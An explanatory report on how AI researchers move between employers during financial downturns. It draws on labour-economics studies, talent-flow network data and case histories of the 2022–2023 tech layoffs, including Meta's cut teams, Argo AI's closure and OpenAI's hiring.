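# Where AI researchers go when technology firms run short of money

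## Who are frontier AI researchers, and how is their movement between firms measured?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they depend on the few people who know how to train them. These researchers are expensive to employ, and so is the computing power they need for their experiments. When money becomes scarce across the technology industry, some of them will change employers, willingly or not. They may gather at the few firms that still have cash (concentration) or spread out over startups, universities and companies outside technology (dispersal). The outcome could affect how fast AI improves, since what researchers get done depends heavily on the computers and colleagues they have.

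A financial shock here means a sudden fall in the money available to firms, through lower share prices, scarcer venture capital or more expensive credit. Technology firms went through one in 2022 and 2023 and laid off many workers. Economists have studied how skilled workers behaved in several earlier shocks, but very little of that research concerns the people who train frontier models, so it matters whom each study counted.

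### A very small group inside very large ones

Frontier researchers are scientists and engineers with direct experience of building or training the most capable AI models. Nobody publishes a headcount, but in May 2025 eight sources gave Reuters estimates of the elite group that ranged from a few dozen people to around a thousand, according to the Gulf Times version of the story. The sources meant people whose work could decide whether a model succeeds or fails, so the number with hands-on experience of a large training run must be higher. Still, the specialist labs were very small until recently. Akash Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that total staff, including lawyers and recruiters, grew from 375 in February 2023 to 770 late that year at OpenAI, and from 85 to 300 at Anthropic.

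Most data describe much bigger populations. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, counting anyone who had published more papers in an AI-related field than in any other. These fields include data science and mathematical optimisation. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) searched American job titles and descriptions for AI keywords and found about 1.2 million "AI talents". If the elite numbers a thousand, it makes up less than 0.1 per cent of that group, and all its members could join the same company without visibly changing the group's average. "Tech workers", the group in most layoff counts, is a looser category still because it includes everyone on a technology company's payroll, whatever their job.

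Findings about AI workers in general can apply to frontier researchers, but only if there is good reason to expect the two groups to behave alike. Sometimes there is, such as when both hold shares in their employer. Often, though, the scarcity of frontier researchers makes similar behavior less likely, because someone who has trained a frontier model and loses a job in a bad year does not compete with thousands of others for the next one, as a data analyst would.

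### Employers and exits

The employers of frontier AI researchers fund research in different ways. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are incumbents, established technology companies that can fund AI work from other profitable businesses such as advertising or cloud computing. Independent labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop frontier models and rely on their own AI revenue and outside capital. New labs, which the press often calls "neolabs", are young companies that former frontier researchers have started with investors' money and that have little or no revenue. Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, runs Thinking Machines Lab, which has hired engineers who worked on ChatGPT, Character.ai and Mistral, according to Euronews (2026). William Fedus, a former OpenAI researcher, leads Periodic Labs, which applies AI to science. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit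 a wall* (2025) includes it among the breakaway startups.

The economists Akcigit and colleagues define an incumbent as any firm, in any industry, that is at least 20 years old and has at least 1,000 employees. This includes old hospital chains of that size but excludes Meta, if its age is counted from its founding in 2004, because their data end in 2021.

How researchers leave their jobs also affects what can be learned from their moves. People who resign choose when to leave and usually have another job lined up, so resignations over-represent people with good offers. In a layoff the employer chooses who leaves, and it tends to let go of people it values less or whose projects it no longer wants. One example is Meta's cut of more than 600 posts in its AI division in October 2025, which Wang and colleagues mention. When a firm closes, everyone leaves at once, whatever their ability. Closures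 therefore give the clearest evidence of where researchers go when they are forced to move, but they have been rare among frontier developers. Career profiles and payroll records normally show only when one job ended and the next began, and omit the reason for leaving.

### What each source of data catches

Online career profiles are the most common source of data on movement between firms. Companies such as Revelio Labs collect them and turn each into a list of jobs with titles, employers and dates. The profiles cover a very large number of people, and coverage is best for technical workers in North America and Europe, but it leans towards younger people and larger, more established firms, as *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) notes. People also update their profiles late. Revelio adjusts for both problems with statistical weights, which help with totals but much less with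 a group as small and unusual as frontier researchers. Late updates are a particular problem for studying a downturn, because a researcher who spends four months out of work and fills in the profile afterwards can easily appear to have moved directly from one job to the next.

Keyword searches also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues removed 135,550 employee records, about 9.5% of their first sample, because "ai" appeared in French phrases such as "j'ai" or "CV" meant curriculum vitae instead of computer vision.

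The second main source joins patents or academic papers to government payroll files. In the United States, these files come from state unemployment insurance and give the work history of nearly all workers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older and Large Firms Produce More Patents* (2026). A patent gives an inventor's name and town, which may fit a dozen people, and usually the company that owns the invention. Payroll records show which of those people worked for that company at about that time. Using this method and two supplementary ones, *Measuring the Characteristics and Employment Dynamics of U.S. Inventors* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2025) identified the person behind 93% of 4.9 million inventor records. Its panel of jobs covers 45 states from 2000 to 2016.

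Payroll data have big advantages over profiles because they include earnings and don't depend on people remembering to update them. But they cover only people who have patented or published, and as Akcigit and Goldschlag point out, many innovations are never patented. An engineer who keeps a huge training run from crashing may have neither a patent nor a paper. The earnings figures also leave out consulting income and unexercised stock options, which could be most of the money for a researcher at a fast-growing lab. The data also arrive late. The paper Akcigit and colleagues released in March 2026 has figures only up to 2021.

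Press reports of named moves are the only source that covers frontier researchers directly and nearly in real time. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) uses material about named people to map the links between frontier developers. It describes a small, dense network centred on OpenAI, which is both the origin and the destination of more moves than any other organisation. Such material is selective because journalists write about famous people who leave and seldom about colleagues who stay, so there is no denominator for calculating a rate of movement. In 2026, Euronews described elite talent as increasingly concentrated among a few frontier labs, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described top researchers continuing to jump between those same labs. These observations are compatible, since a small group of employers can hold most of the researchers even as individuals move between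 them.

### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Much of the evidence on how a crisis or a change of employer affects people comes from difference-in-differences studies. These studies compare a group that went through the event with a similar group that did not, and treat the difference in how much the two groups changed over the same period as the effect. This works only if the groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, so researchers check whether they followed parallel trends beforehand.

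Akcigit and colleagues used the method to compare AI scientists who left universities for industry with scientists in the same field who moved from one university to another at the same age and in the same year. Those who left for industry ended up earning 63% more relative to the comparison group. People who change jobs generally get a raise, so a comparison with scientists who stayed put would have counted part of the gain from changing jobs as an effect of joining industry. The method cannot rule out a difference that appears at the moment of the move, for instance if firms select people who were about to become more productive anyway.

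### Measuring concentration

Two measures of how concentrated a group of workers is among employers can give different results. One is the Herfindahl index, which squares each employer's percentage share of the workers and adds up the squares, so large employers count disproportionately. The index is 10,000 when one employer has all the workers and approaches zero when thousands of employers have a few each.

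The Gini coefficient measures how unequally workers are distributed among the firms in the count. It is based on the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of all workers employed by the smallest 10% of firms, the smallest 20%, and so on. If all firms are the same size, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal they are, the further it sags below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the area of the triangle under the diagonal. It is zero when all firms are the same size and close to 1 when one firm has almost all the workers.

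In a hypothetical market, five employers have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of all researchers. A financial shock then moves researchers between these employers in one direction or the other.

| Invented case | Shares after the move (%) | Herfindahl index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 2,250 | 0.20 |
| The two smallest each lose half their staff to the largest | 42.5, 25, 20, 7.5, 5 | 2,912.5 | 0.37 |
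| The largest loses 10 points to ten new firms of 1% each | 25, 20, 20, 15, 10, and ten firms with 1 | 1,760 | 0.61 |

The Herfindahl index rises when researchers gather in a few firms and falls when they scatter, as a measure of concentration should. The Gini coefficient rises in both cases, and rises most when they scatter, because the count then includes ten more tiny firms, which make the distribution far more unequal. The Herfindahl index is therefore the better guide to where frontier researchers end up. Economists who study hiring often report the Gini coefficient anyway, and changes in it need careful interpretation.

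### The largest study of AI talent flows

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study so far of how AI workers move between companies. The researchers used Revelio's database of about 535 million employment records in 58 countries, and counted a job as AI-related if its title or description contained at least one of 213 terms. When a person left such a job for one at a different parent company, they recorded a flow from the old firm to the new. They did this for every year from 2010 to 2022, separately for firms headquartered in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. For comparison, they built a second network from all other job moves.

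Hiring became much more concentrated. Among firms that took in any AI workers, the 10% with the largest inflows received 55.8% of those workers in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.602 to 0.785. In the American network of 2022, the most central firms were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, but JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors also made the top ten.

AI hiring probably did become more concentrated, but by less than the rise in the raw figures. Non-AI hiring was more concentrated throughout, with a Gini coefficient of around 0.885 and about 83% of inflows going to the top tenth, so AI hiring was moving toward the usual pattern. Part of the rise may also be arithmetic. There were few AI moves in the early years, and when most firms make only one or two hires, the numbers cannot be very unequal. In the most extreme case, Southeast Asia in 2010, all eight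 recipient firms took in the same number. As the network grew, it could gain small recipients as well as large ones, and the invented market above shows how that affects a Gini coefficient. A Herfindahl index of the same flows would help to separate the two effects.

Li and colleagues also tested for preferential attachment, the tendency of firms that have already hired many people to attract more. In their model, a firm's expected number of new hires is proportional to its past hires raised to some power. If the power is 1, a firm with ten times the past hires gets ten times the new ones. Above 1, the leading firms get further ahead. For AI workers, the estimate was 1.046 in the United States, where a tenfold lead in past hires therefore goes with about 11 times the new hires, 1.035 in Europe and 1.239 in Southeast Asia. For non-AI workers, it was below 1 in all three markets (0.965 in the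 United States, or roughly nine times the new hires for a tenfold lead). The American effect for AI workers is statistically clear but small. It also doesn't establish that past hiring causes future hiring, because the estimate doesn't separate out lasting attractions, such as good pay or interesting problems, that would draw people in both periods.

A growing share of AI workers went to a small set of firms, but the firms in that set kept changing. Li and colleagues ranked firms by PageRank, a score that is high for firms that hire from other high-scoring firms, and called the top tenth in each market the core. In the American AI network, on average, 72.6% of core firms were still in the core a year later, compared with 90.5% in the non-AI network. In Europe the figures were 66.9% and 91.0%. Firms outside the core also entered it more often in the American AI network, where 3.6% of them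 did so each year, compared with 1.1% in the American non-AI network.

This turnover in the core may not apply to the largest employers. The American AI network of 2022 had 2,255 firms, roughly 225 of them in the core. Only 159 firms had exchanged AI workers with 34 or more others, so a few hires more or less could move a firm near the core's lower edge in or out. Because the AI network has fewer moves to count, it would show more of this turnover than the non-AI network even if nothing else differed. Amazon and Alphabet could be at the top every year even with a retention rate of 72.6%.

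The study also linked a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's network score to an enterprise value (roughly, the market value of its shares plus its debt, minus its cash) about 2.3% higher the following year, with workforce and assets held constant. It then used a version of difference-in-differences to compare each firm that had jumped sharply up the ranking between 2013 and 2019 with a similar firm that had not. The firms that had jumped gained about 10% in value relative to their matches, with a wide margin of error, and showed no clear gain in earnings. Talent might raise a firm's value, or good prospects might attract both talent and investors. If the second explanation is right, a firm could well become less attractive to researchers when its share price falls, though the study did not test that.

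For frontier researchers, the biggest gap is that the sample includes only publicly traded companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, and Anthropic did not file its registration statement for a public listing, *Form S-1* (2026), until October 26, 2026. A researcher who left Google for OpenAI therefore drops out of the network, as does anyone who started a company or took a university post. This excludes most of the dispersal worth measuring, as well as the best-known cases of concentration.

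The keywords are also broad. They include "reinforcement learning" and "RLHF", a technique for training models on human feedback, but also "semiconductor", "virtual reality" and "logistic regression", a standard statistical method that a bank might use to score loans. The label depends on the job a person leaves, so a physicist who moves into AI research from a job with no AI terms in its description counts as non-AI.

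Li and colleagues ended their series in 2022 because Revelio's coverage of job changes gets worse after that. Their data cover thirteen years in which demand for AI workers mostly grew, and end just before the layoffs of 2023.

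## Where did AI researchers go in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023?

In the year to February 2023, the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by 4.5 percentage points, from almost zero. Technology companies had hired quickly during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap and people stuck at home spent more online. The higher rates led them to cut staff in two waves. According to fDi Intelligence, startups in finance, property, food and transport began layoffs in March 2022, as venture capital became scarce. Large companies joined them in November, after the weaker economy had hurt their share prices, sales and profits.

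On November 9, 2022, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta employees that more than 11,000 of them, about 13%, would lose their jobs. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Message to Meta Employees* (2022), he admitted that he had expected the pandemic surge in online commerce to be permanent and had invested accordingly. In January 2023, Amazon announced just over 18,000 job cuts, Microsoft announced 10,000, and Pichai, in *A difficult decision to set us up for the future*, announced about 12,000 at Google. By June, Meta had cut another 10,000 jobs (Barinka, *Mark Zuckerberg tries to reassure employees*, 2023). Most of these companies were still much larger than before the pandemic. fDi Intelligence calculated that Meta's first round of cuts equaled about a quarter of the jobs it had added since 2019, and Google's about 17%.

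Industry totals usually come from Layoffs.fyi, a website that has tracked technology layoffs since March 2020. It counted 164,969 people laid off in 2022 and 262,682 in 2023, according to NerdWallet (January 2024). The site relies on press reports and company announcements, and Fortune (2023) warned that its data are not exact. Late in 2022, it had counted more than 150,000 layoffs that year, while the data company Crunchbase had counted just over 90,000, according to CIO Dive (2022). NerdWallet also lists 21,000 layoffs at Meta for 2023, but that figure evidently combines both of Meta's rounds, the first of which was in 2022.

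OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as Meta's first cuts, and demand for people who could build such systems rose while other technology workers were losing their jobs. Some companies announced job cuts and a focus on AI at the same time. When Microsoft cut 10,000 jobs, its chief executive told employees in *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity* that AI was bringing the next major wave of computing (Nadella, 2023). AI Business reported in *Google to Lay Off 12,000, Focus on AI Future* that Google was moving staff towards its highest priorities, with AI at the top. A year later, Google was reportedly giving some leading AI researchers and engineers stock worth seven figures to stop OpenAI from hiring them (Fortune, 2024).

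### Two research teams that Meta cut

Layoff totals cover every kind of employee, so the evidence on researchers comes from individual teams. In November 2022, Meta laid off its entire Probability team, 50 people who worked on machine learning infrastructure. The team's leader, Erik Meijer, found another post at Meta, in the organisation that runs PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for building AI models. He stayed until March 2024, when he resigned to found a startup called Automind, as Goldman reported in *The ‘Meta AI mafia’ brain drain continues* (2024).

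Meijer, the only member of the team whose path Goldman followed, first stayed with an incumbent and then left it during a boom, after turning down what Meijer called "stellar offers" from sought-after AI companies. Meijer explained that Automind would build an assistant on top of other companies' models and pay for access to them, so it needed little computing power of its own. Anyone who wanted to train new general-purpose models, Meijer said, had no choice but to join a big technology company, because training costs billions. If that is right, the same layoff could spread people who build products across many companies while moving people who train models to a few large ones.

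The second team was smaller and closer to frontier work. About a dozen scientists at Meta had trained a large language model on proteins instead of text and used it to predict the structures of more than 600 million proteins. Meta disbanded the group in the spring of 2023, according to the Financial Times report in Today in the Markets' *Meta disbands protein-folding team in shift towards commercial AI*. People familiar with the decision described it as part of a move from purely scientific projects to AI that could earn money. The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead* repeats the spring date. Goldman's *Meta axed his AI biology research team* (2024), in Fortune, gives August 2023, which may be when the news came out.

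The team's leader, Alexander Rives, immediately founded a company called EvolutionaryScale with a core group of his former Meta colleagues. In June 2024 it announced more than $142 million in seed funding from investors including Amazon and Nvidia's venture capital arm. Rives said the round was so large because the models needed a great deal of computing power. He had not been very surprised by Meta's decision, since Meta was not a biotechnology company and the team wanted to train much larger models anyway.

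This is a clear case of a layoff leading an incumbent's researchers to form a startup, but they later moved on. By June 2026, within three years of Meta's decision, the team had joined Biohub, a non-profit research organisation that Priscilla Chan and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, founded, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models* (2026). Rives became head of science at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and is also an assistant professor at MIT, according to Biohub's *Alex Rives*. A survey of the researchers' careers would therefore have recorded them at a startup in 2024 and at a non-profit in 2026.

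We can't infer much about rates from either team. The Financial Times noted that Meta still employed thousands of AI scientists and engineers. A dozen people with a shared project and a well-known result also had an unusually good chance of raising money together.

### The closure of Argo AI

The largest AI firm to close in this period was Argo AI, a self-driving car company in Pittsburgh that Ford and Volkswagen had funded with a combined $3.6 billion. It had more than 2,000 workers in July 2022 and announced its closure that October.

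Money for self-driving cars had become scarce. Naughton and Raymunt reported in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (2022) that shares in Aurora Innovation, a leading developer, had fallen about 80% that year and that Argo could not find new investors. Naughton and Welch reported in *SoftBank places big bet autonomous trucks will ‘fundamentally change’ supply chains* (2023) that Amazon had considered rescuing Argo before the faltering economy led it to cut back. But Ford also expected to wait more than five years for a return on the technology, and preferred to develop driver-assistance features that it could sell sooner.

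Among former Argo employees whose destination is known, the largest groups went to the company's two backers, Ford and Volkswagen. Ford hired about 550 for a new subsidiary, Latitude AI (Ford, 2023), or about a quarter of Argo's workforce according to CarSifu's *Ford creates new unit to develop semi-autonomous driving tech*. Volkswagen hired nearly 100 more, according to Reuters' *VW to launch self-driving vehicles in Texas by 2026* (2023). Together, the two companies hired a little under a third of Argo's staff.

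Argo's founders, Bryan Salesky, Pete Rander and Brett Browning, instead started a self-driving truck company, Stack AV, and connected with the Japanese investor SoftBank early in 2023. By September Stack AV had hired 150 people and reportedly had more than $1 billion in backing. Even if all 150 had come from Argo, which Naughton and Welch do not say, the known destinations would account for at most 40% of Argo's staff. The rest, more than 1,200 people, may well have gone to many different employers.

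Argo's employees were also a mixed group. Ford's 550 included people who worked on mapping, cloud systems and test operations as well as machine learning, and few of them would count as frontier researchers. Ford kept a quarter of Argo's workforce in automated driving, but moved them from cars that drive themselves everywhere to a system for use on highways. A count of employers would miss this change of project, which could affect the speed of technical progress as much as a change of employer.

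### Hiring freezes

A hiring freeze affects people who would otherwise have received an offer. Researchers finishing a doctorate in the spring of 2023 were the most exposed, because they had no post to stay in while they waited. Layoff trackers count only people who already had a job, so their totals can't be used to estimate how many lost an offer or never got one.

Meta's hiring freeze began before the November layoffs, and Zuckerberg extended it to the end of March 2023 "with a small number of exceptions". Meta also cut its recruiting department more deeply than most other departments because it planned to hire fewer people in the coming year. In February, before the freeze was due to end, it set up a new generative AI team. The Financial Times reported that by the summer the team had several hundred people, some of whom had transferred from FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab. A company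 that stops hiring can still expand its AI work by moving employees internally, but this doesn't help new graduates.

General data on technology workers show the same pattern. Revelio Labs' *Tech Brother, Where Art Thou?* (2025) found that, among people who changed jobs during the downturn, entry-level employees were the most likely to leave the industry. Their share of moves out of technology was 5.6 percentage points higher than their share of all moves, while the shares for mid-level and senior staff were 4.3 and 1.3 points lower. Few of these entry-level employees had an AI doctorate, and someone with publications on language models was in a much better position in 2023 than a junior web developer, so the figures indicate only the likely direction of the effect for new AI researchers, not its size.

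### Researchers who resigned from Meta

Meta's largest known loss of AI researchers was mainly voluntary. The Wall Street Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg was early in AI* (2023) reported that at least a third of Meta's researchers with published AI work had left. This became the best-known figure about AI researchers in the downturn, but outlets that repeated it gave different periods for the departures.

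Sources disagree about when Meta lost a third of its AI researchers, but the year up to June 2023 is most likely. Business Insider's *Meta lost a third of its AI researchers over the last year* (2023) gives the period as the past year in its headline and text, but as the time since ChatGPT's release, less than seven months, in its bullet-point summary. TechRadar's *Meta was late to the AI party*, citing another outlet, puts the losses in 2022. Another summary of the Journal's reporting, *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, also describes losses over the past year, and a count that stopped in December 2022 would miss nearly all the departures that followed ChatGPT. The period matters because losing a third of a research staff in seven months is almost twice the rate of losing a third in twelve.

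*Where Is Meta's Generative Play?* gives two more precise counts. Six of the 14 people who wrote the paper on LLaMA, the language model Meta released in early 2023, had left, as had eight of the 19 who wrote the paper on OPT, an earlier model. That is more than 40% of each group. Both groups are small, but their members had trained large language models at one of the few companies then doing so, which makes them the closest thing to a sample of frontier researchers in this episode.

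The counts combine people Meta laid off with people who resigned, but the reasons former employees gave for leaving were mostly reasons for resigning. Business Insider mentions burnout and doubts about Meta's future in AI. Researchers working on language models had struggled to get computing power and engineering help, which insiders blamed partly on a lack of enthusiasm from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta was also short of advanced chips, and the computing power it did have often went to individual researchers' pet projects. Meta had one of the most profitable businesses in the world, but a company's cash is of little use to researchers if it doesn't provide them with enough computing power.

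The layoffs probably contributed to resignations as well. *Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of shattering the ‘morale and confidence’* (Prakash, 2023) reported that employees complained that many high performers had lost confidence in the leadership. In an internal survey from late April to early May 2023, only 26% of respondents said they were confident in the leadership. The survey covered employees in general, though, and nobody has shown that researchers who worked near a team that Meta cut were more likely to resign than other researchers.

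Some of those who left became competitors. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two of the main designers of Llama, co-founded Mistral in Paris, where several other former Meta researchers joined them. Business Insider found in 2025 that most of the researchers credited on the Llama paper had left Meta, many of them to join or start rival companies. This is decent evidence that researchers dispersed from Meta, but it would be stronger with a comparison to a normal year, since researchers leave every large lab every year, and a count of the researchers who joined Meta in the meantime.

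### What OpenAI gained

OpenAI was an obvious destination for laid-off AI researchers, and a count of its staff in February 2023 seemed to show that they were going there. Punks & Pinstripes, a network of business executives, worked with the data firm LeadGenius on the profiles of 736 people it described as current OpenAI employees. Its *OPEN AI Is Big Tech's Entrepreneur Exodus* reported that 59 had come from Google, 34 from Meta, 15 from Apple and 11 from Amazon.

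There are good reasons to distrust the count. The Information reported around that time that OpenAI had 375 full-time employees, the same figure Pasricha gave for February 2023. Business Insider's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI has hired tons of former Google and Meta employees* (2023), which publicised the count, described a company of 200-plus people. If 375 is right, about half the profiles belonged to people who were not full-time employees. They might have been contractors, former staff, or people who listed OpenAI for some other reason.

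The count of former Google employees also varies. On its own website, LeadGenius gives 124 among the same 736 employees, rather than 59. The lower number may include only people who came directly from Google and the higher one anybody who had ever worked there, but neither company explains the difference. Depending on the numbers used, former Google employees made up between 8% (59 of 736) and 33% (124 of 375) of OpenAI's staff.

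Even in the original numbers, 119 of the 736 people, or 16%, came from Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon. About half came from technology companies of any size, and 39 came from financial firms such as JP Morgan. These numbers do not support the conclusion Punks & Pinstripes drew from them, that almost all of OpenAI's talent came from big technology companies.

More importantly, a list of current staff and their past employers doesn't show when people moved. OpenAI had been hiring from big technology companies since its founding in 2015, and any of the 59 might have left Google years before the layoffs. Moves with known dates are much rarer. According to The Information, OpenAI hired at least five Google AI employees in the months before ChatGPT's release, and they helped prepare it for launch. Early in 2023 OpenAI hired another Google researcher, and at least four more followed from Google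 Brain, which was then Google's main AI group.

That makes at least ten people, half of whom left Google before it laid anybody off. Those who announced their moves publicly sounded as if they had a good offer. One, Hyung Won Chung, wrote of joining OpenAI after "3 incredible years" at Google Brain. OpenAI was attracting frontier researchers from Google, but the layoffs do not explain the earlier moves and may not explain the later ones.

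OpenAI was far too small to hire many of the people who lost their jobs. By Pasricha's figures, it grew by about 395 people between February and late 2023. Layoffs.fyi counted about 428,000 layoffs in 2022 and 2023, so even if OpenAI had filled every new post from that pool, it would have hired fewer than one in a thousand of those laid off.

### Where technology workers in general went

Most of the others found work quickly, at least at first. In late 2022 Revelio Labs' *You Got Laid Off. What's Next?* reported that over 70% of the workers laid off since March had a new job within three months. CIO Dive, using Revelio's data, reported that 52% of those who found new jobs got a raise, compared with 65% of people who changed jobs voluntarily. Only one in ten moved to a different city. Software engineers found jobs more easily than communications staff.

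These figures cover the opening months of the downturn. When Revelio published them, people Meta laid off in November 2022 had not yet had three months to search for work, and Google and Microsoft had not yet announced their cuts. The figures therefore mostly describe people who left smaller companies while the large ones were still doing fairly well.

By January 2023 the job market had cooled. Megan Slabinski, a manager at the staffing company Robert Half, said that candidates who would have had four or five offers the year before were now getting about two (Sraders, 2023, *As layoffs ripple through Big Tech, where's the talent going?*). Demand had moved from the largest technology companies to small and medium-sized ones, and to education, health care, government and finance. Startups that still had cash could hire good engineers, but many were cutting staff themselves. A few investors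 were already contacting former Google employees through the employees' online chat groups to find co-founders for startups.

Revelio's later study supports Slabinski's account. Before the middle of 2022, about half of technology workers who changed jobs stayed in the industry. By the middle of 2023, more than 60% of job changers were leaving it. Education services' share of the movers grew most, by just over a percentage point, followed by aerospace and defence, energy, and finance. "Education services" may include private training companies as well as universities, so this is not good evidence that researchers were returning to academic work.

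| People who changed jobs in the downturn | Change in employer's prestige | Average pay rise |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in technology | Down 3.5 percentile points | 18.6% |
| Left technology | Down 0.6 percentile points | 12% |

Revelio measured prestige relative to people who changed jobs within technology during the boom of 2021 and 2022. People who stayed in the industry ended up at less prestigious firms, probably because the best-known ones had stopped hiring, but they got the larger raises. Revelio attributes the raises to smaller technology companies offering higher pay to attract people they could not usually hire.

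Most laid-off technology workers moved to smaller companies or other industries because the largest employers had stopped hiring. But those employers kept hiring AI researchers, or paused only briefly, and rivals were competing for the same people. Frontier researchers also had more to lose by leaving the technology industry, because few hospitals or defence companies could offer anything like the computing power needed to train a large model.

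### A shock that spared AI

Meta clearly lost a large number of AI researchers by its own standards in 2022 and 2023, and Google lost at least ten to OpenAI. There is no comparable count for Amazon or Microsoft. Some of Meta's losses may not be losses to incumbents as a group, since a researcher who left Meta for Google still works for an incumbent. The evidence supports the claim that Meta, whose research organisation had particular problems, lost many researchers, but it supports only a weaker claim about incumbents in general.

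The effect of the layoffs is even harder to isolate. A difference-in-differences study would need a similar company that did not cut staff, or some time between the layoffs and the surge in demand for AI. But Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all announced large cuts within three months of each other, and ChatGPT came out in the first of those months. Someone who left Meta in the spring of 2023 might have left because of the cuts, the shortage of chips, or a very good offer.

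The bigger difficulty is that AI kept its funding. Higher interest rates and weak advertising reduced the money for most of what technology companies did, and both the companies and their investors moved what they had towards AI. EvolutionaryScale raised its $142 million about a year after Meta had decided that protein research was not worth funding. The researchers who left had somewhere to go because their skills had become more valuable while most other people's had become less so. If the money for AI disappeared, employers would cut researchers, rivals would stop bidding for them and investors would stop funding their startups, all at about the same time. Someone who wanted to leave Meta as much as the Llama researchers did might then have to stay.

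Argo AI is the closest precedent for a general collapse in AI funding, because money for self-driving cars had collapsed even though other AI funding had not. Of the former employees whose destinations are known, about 650 went to the two large companies that had funded Argo, and no more than 150 went to the founders' startup, which depended on a single very rich investor. This is some evidence that a general collapse would concentrate researchers in large companies. But Argo's machine learning engineers could also look for work elsewhere in AI, where demand was about to take off. They could not count on that if funding collapsed across the field.

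## Do skilled workers move to safer employers when money is short?

AI kept its funding in 2022 and 2023, so evidence about where people go when money is short has to come from other skilled workers. *Flight to Safety* (Bernstein, Townsend and Xu, 2020) tested two opposite predictions about where they go.

A downturn may make workers more afraid of losing their jobs, so they look for larger and better-established employers. This is called a flight to safety, after the way investors move into safer assets in a financial crisis. But workers may also have less to lose by joining a startup in a downturn. People who have lost their jobs give up little, and people who still work at a large company may see fewer prospects there. Startups might then find it easier to hire than in good years, even if the average worker had become more cautious.

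If startups hire fewer people in a recession, they may have fewer jobs to offer, or fewer people may want those jobs. Hiring figures can't distinguish between these explanations without a record of what people look for before any employer has responded.

### Job searches in March 2020

AngelList Talent, a recruitment website used mainly by startups, gave the researchers a record of its users' searches. It covered 178,793 users in the United States from early February to mid-May 2020, with searches up to June. Users had to register to search, and they could filter jobs by company size. The researchers compared searches before and after March 13, when the US government declared a national emergency over COVID-19.

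The average size of firm that people searched for rose by 29%. Searches for firms with more than 500 employees became 20% more likely, a rise of five or six percentage points, since about 30% of all searches were for firms that large. Both figures compare the same person's searches over time, so an influx of cautious newcomers does not explain them. Without that restriction, the rise in firm size was 25%. People also became less picky, accepting lower minimum salaries, considering more locations and kinds of work, and looking at internships and contract jobs more often.

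Applications changed less than searches. The same person applied to firms that were 8% larger and 16% more likely to have raised a series B round (usually the second big round of venture capital) or a later one. The average firm receiving an application had 26 employees, so 8% is about two people. Few would call a startup of 28 people a safe employer, so the change in funding stage is more meaningful. Anyone who gave up on startups and applied directly to a company like Microsoft would have disappeared from the data. Applications per job posting fell by 14.1% overall, perhaps partly because of such people, but AngelList's records don't show where they went.

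### The applicants startups lost

The fall in applications was entirely at the smaller startups.

| Change after March 13, 2020 | Startups with fewer than 50 employees | Larger startups |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per posting | Down 21.4% | No decline |
| Applicants' average experience | Down 4.2% | No significant decline |
| Applicants' average quality score | Down 8.1% | No significant decline |
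| Applicants the firm asked to meet | Down 45% | Little or no decline |

A startup that lowered its requirements in the crisis would also have attracted weaker applicants. To check for this, Bernstein and colleagues compared applications to the same posting before and after March 13 and found similar results.

People with above-median experience, or an above-median score from AngelList's own rating of applicants, accounted for all of the extra fall at early-stage startups. Weaker candidates did not turn away from these startups any more than from other firms. The researchers suggest that good candidates more often have a job at an established company that will survive the recession, so they have more to lose by leaving for a startup when startups are more likely to fail. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not measure how secure anyone's current job was.

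The applicants that small startups invited to interview were as good as before, which suggests that the startups responded by hiring fewer people instead of weaker ones, though the data do not include hires. Startups short of cash could not easily offer more money, and offering more shares would have done little to attract candidates who expected the company to fail.

The researchers repeated the analysis for the same weeks of 2019 and found no significant change, which rules out a regular spring pattern in job searches. The same-person comparison includes only people who searched both before and after mid-March. Many of them had presumably failed to get a startup job and might have tried larger firms for that reason. But people also failed to get startup jobs in 2019, and they did not shift towards larger firms.

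The comparison with 2019 can't rule out causes specific to 2020. Remote work is one possible cause, since it let people apply to large companies far away, but the results were similar for local searches and applications. People may also have wanted a large employer's health insurance during the pandemic, which is harder to rule out.

In the published version, Bernstein, Townsend and Xu (2024) concluded that new job seekers did not make up for the applicants that less-established startups lost. The first prediction fit 2020 better, but that year was a poor test of the second, which depends on many skilled people losing their jobs. Most of the layoffs that spring were in restaurants, travel and hotels. If the shock had started in the technology industry, far more engineers would have been looking for work, and startups might have found hiring much easier.

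### Wanting a safe job and getting one

Established firms can receive more applications without hiring more people. In Italy, workers moved in roughly the opposite direction during recessions. *The Collapse of Human Capital Ladders in Recessions* (2026) measures net poaching, the number of workers a firm hires from other firms minus the number it loses to them. When unemployment rises, net poaching shifts away from high-productivity firms and towards low-productivity ones. Workers normally move up from less productive firms to more productive ones, but in a recession many are unable to.

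This does not directly contradict a flight to safety, because productive firms are not always the financially safest. It fits Revelio Labs' finding that technology workers moved to less prestigious firms in 2022 and 2023. Nearly everyone may want to work for a strong company, but workers can still end up at weaker ones if the strong companies have stopped hiring. Frontier researchers would be an exception only as long as the incumbents kept hiring them, as they mostly did in 2023.

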